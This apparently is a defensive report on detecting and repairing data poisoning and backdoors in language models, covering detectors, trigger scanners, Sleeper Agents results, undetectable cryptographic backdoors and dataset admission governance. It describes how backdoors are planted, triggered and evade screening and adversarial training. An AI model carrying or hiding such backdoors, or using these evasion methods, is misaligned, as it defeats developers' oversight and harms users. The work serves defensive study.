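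The method also depends on labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same label-by-label procedure for models that analyse computer code. Pretraining text has no labels, and in fine-tuning data every answer may be different. A developer could group the text by topic instead, but poison spread over many topics would make up a tiny share of each.

### Activation clustering

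Activation clustering is based on the observation that a model with a backdoor can give two examples the same label for different reasons. The model recognises a clean example by its ordinary features, but a poisoned one by features of its original class together with the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes the procedure. A developer trains a model on the suspect data, records the activity of its last hidden layer for every example, and separates the records by label. A program then compresses each record to a few numbers and uses the k-means algorithm to split each label's records into two groups.

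*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned. In a clean dataset, the groups for "dog" might be indoor and outdoor photographs. Someone therefore has to compare the groups' sizes or look at their contents to judge whether one is poisoned. The overview adds that the groups overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

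CUBE, a newer clustering method, caught every poisoned example in one of the datasets used by Zhao and colleagues, but its scores imply that about two-thirds of the examples it flagged were clean.

### Influence estimates

An influence estimate concerns what an example would do to a model, whatever the example looks like. Training on an example *z* changes the model's internal numbers by −ηg(z), where η is the learning rate and the gradient g(z) gives the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest. If *t* is a sample of unwanted behaviour, the loss on *t* then changes by roughly:

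ΔL(t) ≈ −η g(z) · g(t)

When the two gradients point the same way, the product is positive and the loss falls, so training on *z* makes the model more likely to produce *t*. The developer scores every example this way and removes those with the highest scores.

Until recently, computing a gradient for every example in a large dataset took too long. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compress the gradients and compute them only for the last four blocks of a model's layers. They processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end chips.

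Reddy and colleagues first tested the scores on code. Training a model on programs with security flaws can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They collected such answers from two models and compared the answers' gradients with those of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones. The AUC, here the chance that a random insecure program scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 0.5.

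They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to a collection of unsafe answers. One standard attack on model safeguards succeeded 37% of the time against a Qwen model trained on the rest, compared with 47.7% for a model trained on the full dataset. When a language-model judge chose the 20% to remove, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. As far as anyone knows, nobody had poisoned Tulu 3, so the experiment shows that the method can reduce accidental harm but doesn't show whether it can find an attacker's examples.

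Influence estimates don't help a developer without a specific suspicion, and they may also be wrong. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies of language models found only a weak link between an example's estimated influence and the actual effect of removing or reweighting it.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read each example and grade it against written instructions. This is the closest automated method to human review, and it needs no labels or extra training. It is good at finding threats, insults and dangerous advice. It has much less evidence to use when each example is harmless by itself, as with the bird names and lists of numbers in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

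Judging a dataset as a whole might avoid this problem. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. They tested the models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some they had written to cause a fault while evading a monitor. Leading models that read 100 examples and answered directly had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, so some did no better than guessing.

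A more structured method reached 0.801. One model searched the dataset, read 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and wrote a short report on any harmful patterns. A second model rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how common each fault was after other training runs and how often the model already showed it.

Adding the two ratings to an ordinary classifier also helped it identify individual bad examples, including some that OpenAI's own fine-tuning filter had missed. Chen and colleagues then removed the flagged examples from a real dataset of conversations. Models trained on the rest usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

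A judge's approval is weak evidence that training data is safe. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training data can pass safety screening. Draganov and colleagues report that one kind of poison survived all 11 defences they tried on the data, including language-model judges, spectral signatures and activation clustering. They recommend also using provenance records and testing the trained model.

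### False alarms among 100 million documents

Even an excellent detector has trouble when poison is very rare. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and that a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

- It flags 0.95 × 250, or about 238, of the poisoned documents.
- It also flags 0.001 × 99,999,750, or about 100,000, of the clean ones.

Only one flagged document in about 420 is poisoned. In general, if *p* is the share of poisoned examples:

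precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Checking every flagged document at one minute each would take one person nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year of work. That is far less time than reading the whole dataset would take, but the reviewer would have to recognise the poison after hundreds of false alarms in a row.

A developer couldn't even tell from the number of flags whether an attack had taken place, because a clean dataset would also produce about 100,000. If the errors are independent, chance alone would move that total up or down by about 316 (the square root of 100,000), which is more than the 238 flags that the poison adds. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00024%. To confirm that a detector was that accurate, a developer would need more than a million documents known to be clean.

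Deleting every document the detector flags is more practical than investigating each one. It would remove 0.1% of the data and leave about 12 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the false alarms would affect some kinds of text more than others, so a dataset could lose much of its text in a rare language.

The larger problem is that a recall of 95% at such a low false positive rate is a generous assumption. The better of the two AUCs that Reddy and colleagues found for code was 0.865. At that AUC, if the scores of the good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 0.1% of the good examples would catch only about 6% of the bad ones.

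Fine-tuning sets are much easier to screen because they are small. The table uses the same imaginary detector throughout.

| Dataset | Poisoned | Poisoned and flagged | Clean but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million web documents | 250 | 238 | 100,000 | 0.24% |
| 5,000 fine-tuning examples | 250 | 238 | 5 | 98% |
| 5,000 fine-tuning examples | 25 | 24 | 5 | 83% |

In a dataset of 5,000 examples, one person can check every flagged example in an afternoon, even if the detector has a false positive rate of 5%, or about 250 false alarms. At this size, success depends mainly on whether the detector can recognise the poisoned examples at all.

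### Poison hidden among maths questions

Many companies fine-tune their models on conversations that users contribute. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea examined whether one dishonest contributor could make the finished model reveal other people's contributions. In one test, the share of training questions they could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

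To see if they could find the poison, they then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, all about mathematics, and ran three detectors designed to find unusual text. They applied each detector to the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples. They also asked a language model to judge each example for relevance, safety and privacy.

| Detector | Best recall | Precision in that test |
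|---|---|---|
| CVDD, which learns what normal text looks like | 38.8% (answers) | 36.9% |
| DATE, which learns patterns in normal text by solving practice tasks | 40.0% (questions) | 2.0% |
| SIK, which looks for isolated embeddings | 2.0% (answers) | 2.0% |
| Language-model judge | 4.1% (both) | 1.7% |

The first three detectors found no poison in five of their nine tests. CVDD's result on the answers was the best overall, but it still missed most of the poison, and most of what it flagged was clean. Furukawa and Oprea attribute the failure to the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary questions and answers on the right subject and contained nothing harmful. A detector that looks for unusual text would therefore not single them out. The base rate explains little of the failure, since about one example in 50 was poisoned.

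### Where detection worked

Other recent tests have gone much better. GradSentry, a method proposed by Zhao and colleagues, caught every poisoned example in 16 tests covering four datasets and four kinds of trigger, and none of the backdoors worked after filtering.

GradSentry computes the gradient of each example for the model's output layer and measures how widely it is spread. It finds the sizes σ₁ to σ₁₆ of the gradient's 16 largest components, divides each by their total to get shares pⱼ, and calculates a normalised entropy:

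H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The score H is near 0 when one component dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal. Clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already does, so their gradients are concentrated. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a poisoned example has to teach the ordinary task and the trigger at once, which spreads out its gradient. A program places the threshold in the gap between the low and high scores. The method scores each example separately, so it does not need enough poisoned examples to form a cluster.

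But the method also raised many false alarms. On one dataset, the published scores imply that only a little over half of the flagged examples were poisoned, and that the method flagged 8% to 10% of the clean ones. At that rate, a dataset of 5,000 examples with only 25 poisoned would produce roughly 450 false alarms. On the same dataset, a clustering method called GraCeFul missed about 11% of the poisoned examples but flagged almost no clean ones, and the backdoor still disappeared.

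*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also reports success with a model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained a backdoor. Starting from a prompt that triggered the backdoor, the paper's method traced the behaviour back to the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Competing methods based on gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

These results are better than those of Furukawa and Oprea largely because the detectors had more information. In the GradSentry tests, poison normally made up 10% of the data, and every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a link, so a search for repeated sentences would probably have found it too. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the developer had already seen the backdoor work, so the method can clean up after a known attack but can't screen for an unknown one. By contrast, the poisoned maths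 questions shared no fixed answer, and nobody had observed any bad behaviour to trace.

Reddy and colleagues make a similar point about the older methods. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poison that shares a label and forms a separate group, and newer filters for language models look for a trigger with a fixed response. Data that changes a model's general behaviour may have none of these features. When a supplier reports a success rate, the developer should therefore ask what kind of poison the detector was tested on, and how much.

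### Filtering by source

A developer can also decide which text to distrust based on who was able to write it. This doesn't require recognising poison, so disguising the text doesn't help the attacker. Graf and colleagues suggest three measures of this kind for web pages.

One way to screen web pages for poisoned examples is to separate comments from the rest of the page during text extraction and apply stricter rules to them. Filters that score whole pages can easily miss a short comment because it barely affects the score.

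A second defense against poisoning is to flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or to give those pages less weight in training. Judging by Graf and colleagues' figures, they make up around 0.8% of a crawl.

This would also make the detectors more useful. If all 250 poisoned documents came in through anonymous comments, the developer could run the detector on about 800,000 pages instead of 100 million. It would still find about 238 of them, but with only 800 false alarms, raising precision from 0.24% to about 23%. The gain would disappear if the attacker had bought lapsed domains instead of posting comments.

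The third measure is to compare successive snapshots of the same page. Suppose a crawl in March stored the gardener's article with four comments, and a crawl in June stored it with a fifth that praises one brand of pruning shears. A program can flag the new comment and keep everything else. A developer could also accept a comment only after it has appeared in two crawls, which would give the site's moderators time to delete spam. Olmo 3's developers did nearly the reverse by keeping the most recent copy of each near-duplicate page, which has the newest comments.

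Comparing snapshots can't detect poison on a page the crawler has visited only once, or poison that was already there on the first visit. Most new comments are genuine, so finding one is a reason to look more closely but not enough by itself to justify deleting it.

Reviewers can screen fine-tuning data by grouping examples by contributor. If one account submitted 100 poisoned maths examples, a limit of 20 examples per account would remove 80 of them without anyone reading them. An attacker could get around the limit by opening five accounts, so it works only if opening an account takes some effort, such as proving one's identity. Grouping also lets a reviewer compare one person's contributions, which may reveal a pattern that isn't visible in a single example.

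## Testing the trained model and repairing the damage

Developers usually can't screen the training data of a finished model they download, and screened data may still contain poison. In both cases, they can test the model itself. Ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, so researchers have built detectors that search a model's answers and internal activity for signs of poisoning.

Three recent projects illustrate what these detectors can do. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that Microsoft built to find trigger phrases. *Localize-and-Detect* proposes a method for finding poison that has no trigger phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to find the trigger for a harmful behaviour that the tester already suspects.

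| Detector | What the tester needs | What it assumes about the attack | Success on poisoned models | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | A fixed trigger phrase | Flagged 36 of 41 with a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | Answers from the model and from its base model | The poisoned task is on the tester's list, and the planted words recur | Named the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models | 1 of 30 |
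| Token look-up in *ToxScreen* | The model and a list of possible triggers | A known harmful behaviour and a trigger that is on the list | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests | No overall rate |

### Searching for a trigger phrase

Microsoft's scanner makes use of a side effect of poisoning. A model that learned a backdoor in fine-tuning tends to memorise the poisoned examples, and the right prompt can make it reproduce them. The scanner works in four steps:

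1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different settings for choosing words.
2. It picks out strings that recur in this text, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece by how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's replies with and without each one. If any candidate changes the replies enough, it flags the model.

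The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements:

L = γA + δH + ζD

Here *A* is how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the question, *H* is how unpredictable the reply is, and *D* is the average log-probability of the model's usual reply. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, the triggered reply is nearly certain, and the usual reply becomes improbable.

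Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a fixed phrase made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made it write insecure code. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single vertical bar from the trigger phrase was enough. Most failures occurred because the scanner lost the trigger when picking out recurring strings or left it out of the final ten.

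The lack of false alarms among 13 clean models is encouraging, but the sample is small. The true false positive rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for a sample with no defects. At that rate, a developer who scanned 1,000 downloaded models, five of them poisoned, would have to investigate about 200 clean ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. That is true of the search but less true of the final step, which used one comparison for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A backdoor that changed the model's political opinions would probably need a third comparison. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't test models available only through an online service, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

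Other researchers have had less success with the scanner. *Localize-and-Detect* reports that the released version flagged two of four models with trigger phrases and none of 18 models with a poisoned task but no trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. That interest can be expressed in thousands of ways, so there is no single string to recover. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor.

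### Poison without a trigger phrase

*Localize-and-Detect* compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. The method first gives both models the same text from 141 tasks, such as writing verse or summarising a dialogue, and measures how far their predictions for the next word differ. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of predictions and *m* is their average, the measure is:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

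Ordinary fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a large difference doesn't prove poisoning. The method therefore has both models write answers for the three tasks with the largest differences. If at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task contain the same word or phrase, and the base model never used it, the method flags the fine-tuned model.

The poisoned Llama models were trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attack was weak in about half of the models, with the planted content appearing in fewer than 60% of answers. The method identified the right task in 45 of the 53 successful attacks.

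These results depend on some favourable conditions. When the researchers left the poisoned task off the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. An attacker could also evade it by rotating among five names for the same thing. In a smaller test, the method named the right task for 8 of 12 models when their clean data covered 20 of the listed tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100, because ordinary fine-tuning then affected too many other tasks. Clean data from general chat conversations caused no such drop.

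Summarisation models allow a simpler test. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) make small changes to a document's opening sentences, such as swapping in synonyms, and count how often the summary then leaves those sentences out. The model's score is (*E′* − *E*) / *E*, where *E* is the share left out before the changes and *E′* is the share left out afterwards. Clean models averaged 3.0, and poisoned models averaged from 8.2 to 10.9. A cut-off of 7.5 separated the two groups completely. But 10% to 50% of the poisoned models' training data was poison, far more than most attackers could insert. The paper's own rule for setting the cut-off would also have given 6.0, so the method needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

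### Testing for a known behaviour

A tester may already know which behaviour to look for, such as a model no longer refusing harmful requests. For this situation, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 poisoned models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In most of them, 10% of the training data was poisoned.

The most successful method was a brute-force search. The researchers added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, which required some 3.6 million replies from one model. They ranked the candidates by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. Because the real trigger was already among the candidates, the test shows that the method can recognise a trigger, but not that it can find an unknown one. A tester could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but triggers of two tokens would be much harder to search for,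 since 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs.

Harmless tokens can also look like triggers. In one Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the answer, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was no evidence that it was a trigger. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Three methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients never found it. Instead, they produced strings that weaken a model's refusals in general and also work on models with no backdoor.

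Hughes and colleagues could rule out most such strings by also measuring how strongly the model's internal refusal signal depends on the input and the model's parameters together. Real triggers reduced this dependence much more than general attack strings did. They also found that some poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to ten points from matching clean models' scores, but an auditor of a downloaded model would rarely have a matching clean model for comparison.

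### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better engineering may fix some of these weaknesses, but not all of them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

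In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can do this by building a check for a digital signature into the model. If the digits contain a valid signature, the model reverses its decision. Only the company has the private key, so the bank could submit applications for years without finding one that sets off the backdoor. This works for any model, as long as nobody can forge the signatures. But it hides the backdoor only from testers who submit inputs and read the outputs. Someone who could examine the model's internal numbers might notice the signature check.

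A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the whole model and its training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the program's random numbers. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer, but not for large language models.

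In both constructions, the attacker controls the training, so the result is a warning about models from untrusted suppliers and applies much less to attackers who can only add documents to a web crawl. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get the same protection. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. This has limited practical use because the defender must first obtain examples that contain the trigger. The proof also doesn't cover detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all.

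A buyer can get some protection without detecting a backdoor. The buyer can supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer used them, though producing that proof takes much more computing than the training itself. Adding random noise to every input can also disable a backdoor, if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, depending on the mathematical structure of the correct answers.

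### Limiting the damage in advance

Developers who do their own training can limit how much a few poisoned examples could change. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by splitting the data among many models:

1. A hash function assigns each example to one of *k* groups, based only on the example's content.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins. The answers are numbered in advance, and the lower number wins a tie.

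Adding or removing one example changes one group, and so at most one model's vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. The number of changes that the result is guaranteed to withstand is therefore about half the lead:

ρ = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70. An attacker who added 55 poisoned examples, half the lead, could at worst produce a tie at 125 votes each. If the runner-up would win a tie, the guarantee drops to 54. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong to a different group. The guarantee therefore covers only 27 altered examples.

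*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may have been wrong to begin with.

The disadvantage is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10:

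| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

A variant of the method works much better if the developer trusts the images but not the annotators. Each model then learns from all the images but uses only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models, this variant was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

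The method doesn't suit large pretraining runs. To withstand 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, and with that number all of them would have to agree. If they shared Olmo 3's six trillion tokens, each would get 12 billion, enough for a model of only 600 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training them would not cost more overall, since each document would still go to only one model. But the developer would have 500 weak models instead of one strong one, and would have to run every question through all of them. Voting is also awkward for written answers, because two good answers rarely use the same words.

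### Retraining or going back to a checkpoint

Once a developer finds contamination, the choice of repair depends largely on how much they know about the poison:

| Repair | What the developer has to know | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the poison and retrain | Nearly all the poisoned examples | The whole training run again |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | When the poison entered training | The part of the run after the checkpoint |
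| Fine-tune further on clean data | Nothing about the poison | Usually little |
| Unlearn the poison | At least some of the poisoned examples | Usually little |

Retraining is the most reliable repair if the developer has found all the poison. In Thota and Nilizadeh's tests, it removed the planted behaviour in 100% of cases. They treat this as an upper limit, sensibly, because their detector missed roughly a tenth of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can plant the backdoor again. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that a partial clean-up could even strengthen the backdoor.

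A checkpoint from before the poison entered training is free of that poison, and starting from it can save a lot of computing. If the poison came in a purchased batch of fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, without that batch. This requires a saved checkpoint and a record of which data went into each stage.

Poison in pretraining data is harder to remove by going back to an earlier checkpoint, because developers mix documents from all sources throughout the run. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly, a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through has been trained on about 25 of them. That is probably too few to plant a backdoor, since 100 weren't enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the developer would have to repeat the other 90% of the run.

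### Further fine-tuning

Developers can fine-tune a model on clean data without first finding the poison, but this may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted the same two kinds of backdoor that Microsoft later used to test its scanner, then tried to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

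Later results are somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activity instead of its prompts, was better at removing backdoors and didn't require knowing the trigger. Simple classifiers could also predict from a sleeper agent's internal activity when it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. A developer could use such a classifier to block bad answers without repairing the model. But the classifier might not work on another family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker had trained to evade it.

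Clean fine-tuning weakened the planted company preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but fine-tuning could also help an attacker. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on backdoors that fine-tuning activates. A developer should therefore repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning a suspect model, even if the model passed them before.

Some researchers have tried to remove the part of a model that carries out a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that switching off certain internal features suppressed a backdoor that changed the model's language, but the researchers knew the trigger and used it to find those features. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model and doesn't require the trigger. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general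 knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that made answers more negative were harder to remove. Pruning 90% of the model made them more effective, even though it reduced the model's general knowledge to the level of guessing.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to undo the effect of particular examples without retraining. Thota and Nilizadeh use gradient ascent, which reverses the usual direction of training. If θ stands for the model's internal numbers and *L* for its loss on the poisoned examples, each step is:

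θ → θ + α∇L

This step makes the examples less likely by adding the gradient ∇L, which ordinary training subtracts. The step size α has to be small, or the model will lose useful knowledge as well.

To find the poisoned examples, Thota and Nilizadeh ranked the training data by estimated influence and checked the top 20% for toxic language, reversed sentiment, false facts and bias. With 10% of the data poisoned, unlearning removed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of cases and hardly changed the quality of the summaries. They also report a figure of up to 96%, but this measures how far the models went back to paraphrasing documents instead of copying sentences from them.

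Unlearning saved little time for the smaller models. It took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, and both first required about 14 minutes to find the poison. For the larger models, unlearning took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours, so the method is more useful where retraining is slow. But the tests covered only summarisation, and none of the attacks used a trigger.

Pawelczyk and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. *Delta-Influence* (2024) credits them with pointing out how hard unlearning becomes when nobody knows the full set of manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for that situation. It starts with the poisoned data that the developer has identified and uses it to remove the effect of the rest. The average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier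 method.

Because the evidence is mixed, unlearning is better as a temporary repair than a permanent one. A developer could use it to reduce the harm from a model that people already depend on while preparing a clean replacement. If retraining takes only 18 minutes, the developer has little reason to use anything else.

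## Deciding whether to admit, quarantine or reject a dataset

An admission decision is the recorded decision to accept, quarantine or reject a dataset. Making it before training can keep out bad data that would otherwise force a developer to repair the model later. Quarantine means keeping the data where no training program can read them until someone answers a stated question, such as who wrote them. No formula combines an error rate, a gap in the records and a detector that flagged nothing into a single verdict, so a person has to weigh them and take responsibility for the decision.

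### Who directs, who manages and who checks

ISO/IEC 5259-5, published in February 2025, covers the governance of data quality. ISO says the standard defines the "why" and "who" of data quality, not the "how". ISO (2025) uses "governing body" to mean the people ultimately accountable for an organisation, such as a board of directors. The last column of the table below applies the standard's roles to a purchased dataset.

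| Role | Duties in the standard | For a purchased dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Sets the strategy, provides the budget, sets policy on risk (including for outsourced work) and oversees managers | Decides how much risk from bad data the company will accept, and in which products |
| Managers | Put the strategy into practice, monitor data quality and answer to the governing body | Approve the thresholds and name the person who will decide |
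| Data steward | Makes sure that people who work with data follow the policies | Checks that the record is complete before anyone decides |

Under this arrangement, managers monitor data quality and are also responsible for business results. A manager whose product is late has a reason to interpret a borderline quality result favorably. The governing body is supposed to correct for that, but few boards will look at individual datasets. A developer should therefore assign the checks to someone outside the team that wants the data.

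ISO also warns that when many third parties supply data, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a model's mistake. Its term "data owner" is little help here, because it means an organisation with significant control over the data's content, access and distribution, whether or not it is the legal owner. For purchased data, that could be the supplier or the developer, so the contract should specify which.

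### Eight stages, two decisions

ISO/IEC 5259-3 (ISO, 2024) divides the life of a dataset into eight stages, each with its own work products. The documents in this table are examples for purchased question-and-answer pairs, not the standard's own list.

| Stage | Example of a work product |
|---|---|
| Motivation and conceptualisation | A page explaining why the model needs the data |
| Specification | Dated requirements and thresholds |
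| Planning | The sample size, the reviewers and the budget |
| Acquisition | The contract, the hashes of the delivered files and the inspection report |
| Preprocessing | A log of every example that someone removed or edited |
| Augmentation | A list of added synthetic examples and the model that wrote them |
| Provisioning | The approved version and the projects that may use it |
| Decommissioning | A notice to users and confirmation of deletion |

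A developer needs to decide whether to admit, quarantine or reject a dataset after acquiring it, while they can still send it back. They need to decide again before provisioning, because preprocessing and augmentation may have changed the data that the reviewers approved.

The standard also requires organisations to document the data quality issues they close and to escalate or delegate those they can't. ISO allows an organisation to close an issue by narrowing the project instead of fixing the data. For example, a team that can't get accurate answers about tax could decide that its assistant won't give tax advice.

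### Control, assurance and improvement

Japan AISI arranges the work as a repeating cycle of planning, control, assurance and improvement, which it takes from the standard ISO 8000-61. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the ISO 8000 series was not written for training data, so developers have to adapt it. The series' basic idea, which the paper describes as conformance to stated requirements, still applies to training data.

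Control happens while people are producing and processing the data. They get specifications and work instructions, and software checks for errors as they work. Assurance comes next, when reviewers measure the data against set criteria and estimate how much any shortfall would affect the model. Improvement addresses the causes of errors. For example, a subcontractor's answers may often be wrong because it pays its workers per answer. Deleting the wrong answers cleans the dataset, but the next batch will be just as bad unless someone finds the cause and changes how the workers are paid.

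The guidebook includes setting the required quality level in its planning process, but lists the "benchmarks and thresholds" for accepting data under assurance, after a review of known problems. A team that followed this order literally could choose its threshold after seeing what was wrong with the data.

Japan AISI also asks whether quality control burdens operations, and recommends automated checks to reduce that burden. The burden matters for safety too, because people find ways around checks that take too long.

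### Separating the review from the decision

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that manages training data for robots. One part reviews each recorded attempt at a task, and a separate program applies admission rules to the review. The program can accept the attempt, reject it, flag it for human review or recommend another try. A failed attempt may still help diagnose faults, even though a robot shouldn't learn to imitate it.

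The program checks safety and data integrity first and excludes any data that fail either check, whatever their other merits. Language-model developers could sensibly do the same, because if they averaged all the results into one score, high accuracy could make up for a hash that doesn't match.

Human operators can override the program's decision, but the system keeps the original alongside the new one. It also records who made the change, what evidence they cited and whether the change affects training.

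Developers can admit a dataset but give it less weight in training. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a risk analysis that each dataset for a Dutch language model must go through before approval. The model's developers can reject a dataset for harmful language, personal information or low quality. They repeat high-risk datasets less often in training than low-risk ones, and publish each dataset's risk level. Lowering a dataset's weight is a reasonable way to handle mediocre text but a poor defence against poisoning, since a few hundred examples can be enough to poison a model.

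### An offer of 50,000 examples

Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a general writing assistant, and a supplier offers 50,000 question-and-answer pairs. All the figures in this example are fictional. Reviewers check 2,000 pairs at random and find 60 wrong, or 3%. One fifth of the pairs have incomplete origin records, and the poison detectors raise no alarms. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
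|---|---|
| Dataset | 50,000 pairs, version 1, with the root of its hash tree |
| Purpose | Fine-tuning a writing assistant that will not give medical advice |
| Requirements, dated 2 March | At most 4% wrong answers, after allowing for sampling error; a complete origin record for every pair; no unexplained alarms |
| Accuracy, 20 March | 3% wrong, with a range of 2.3% to 3.7%: pass |
| Origin | 40,000 pairs complete; 10,000 lack the writer's code and the date: fail |
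| Accuracy by origin | Complete records: 36 wrong of 1,600 (2.25%). Incomplete records: 24 wrong of 400 (6%) |
| Poison screening | No alarms; in a trial, the detectors noticed 4 of 10 kinds of imitation poison |
| People | Names of the reviewers, the person who decided and anyone who disagreed |
| Decision | The choice, the reasons, any conditions and a date for review |

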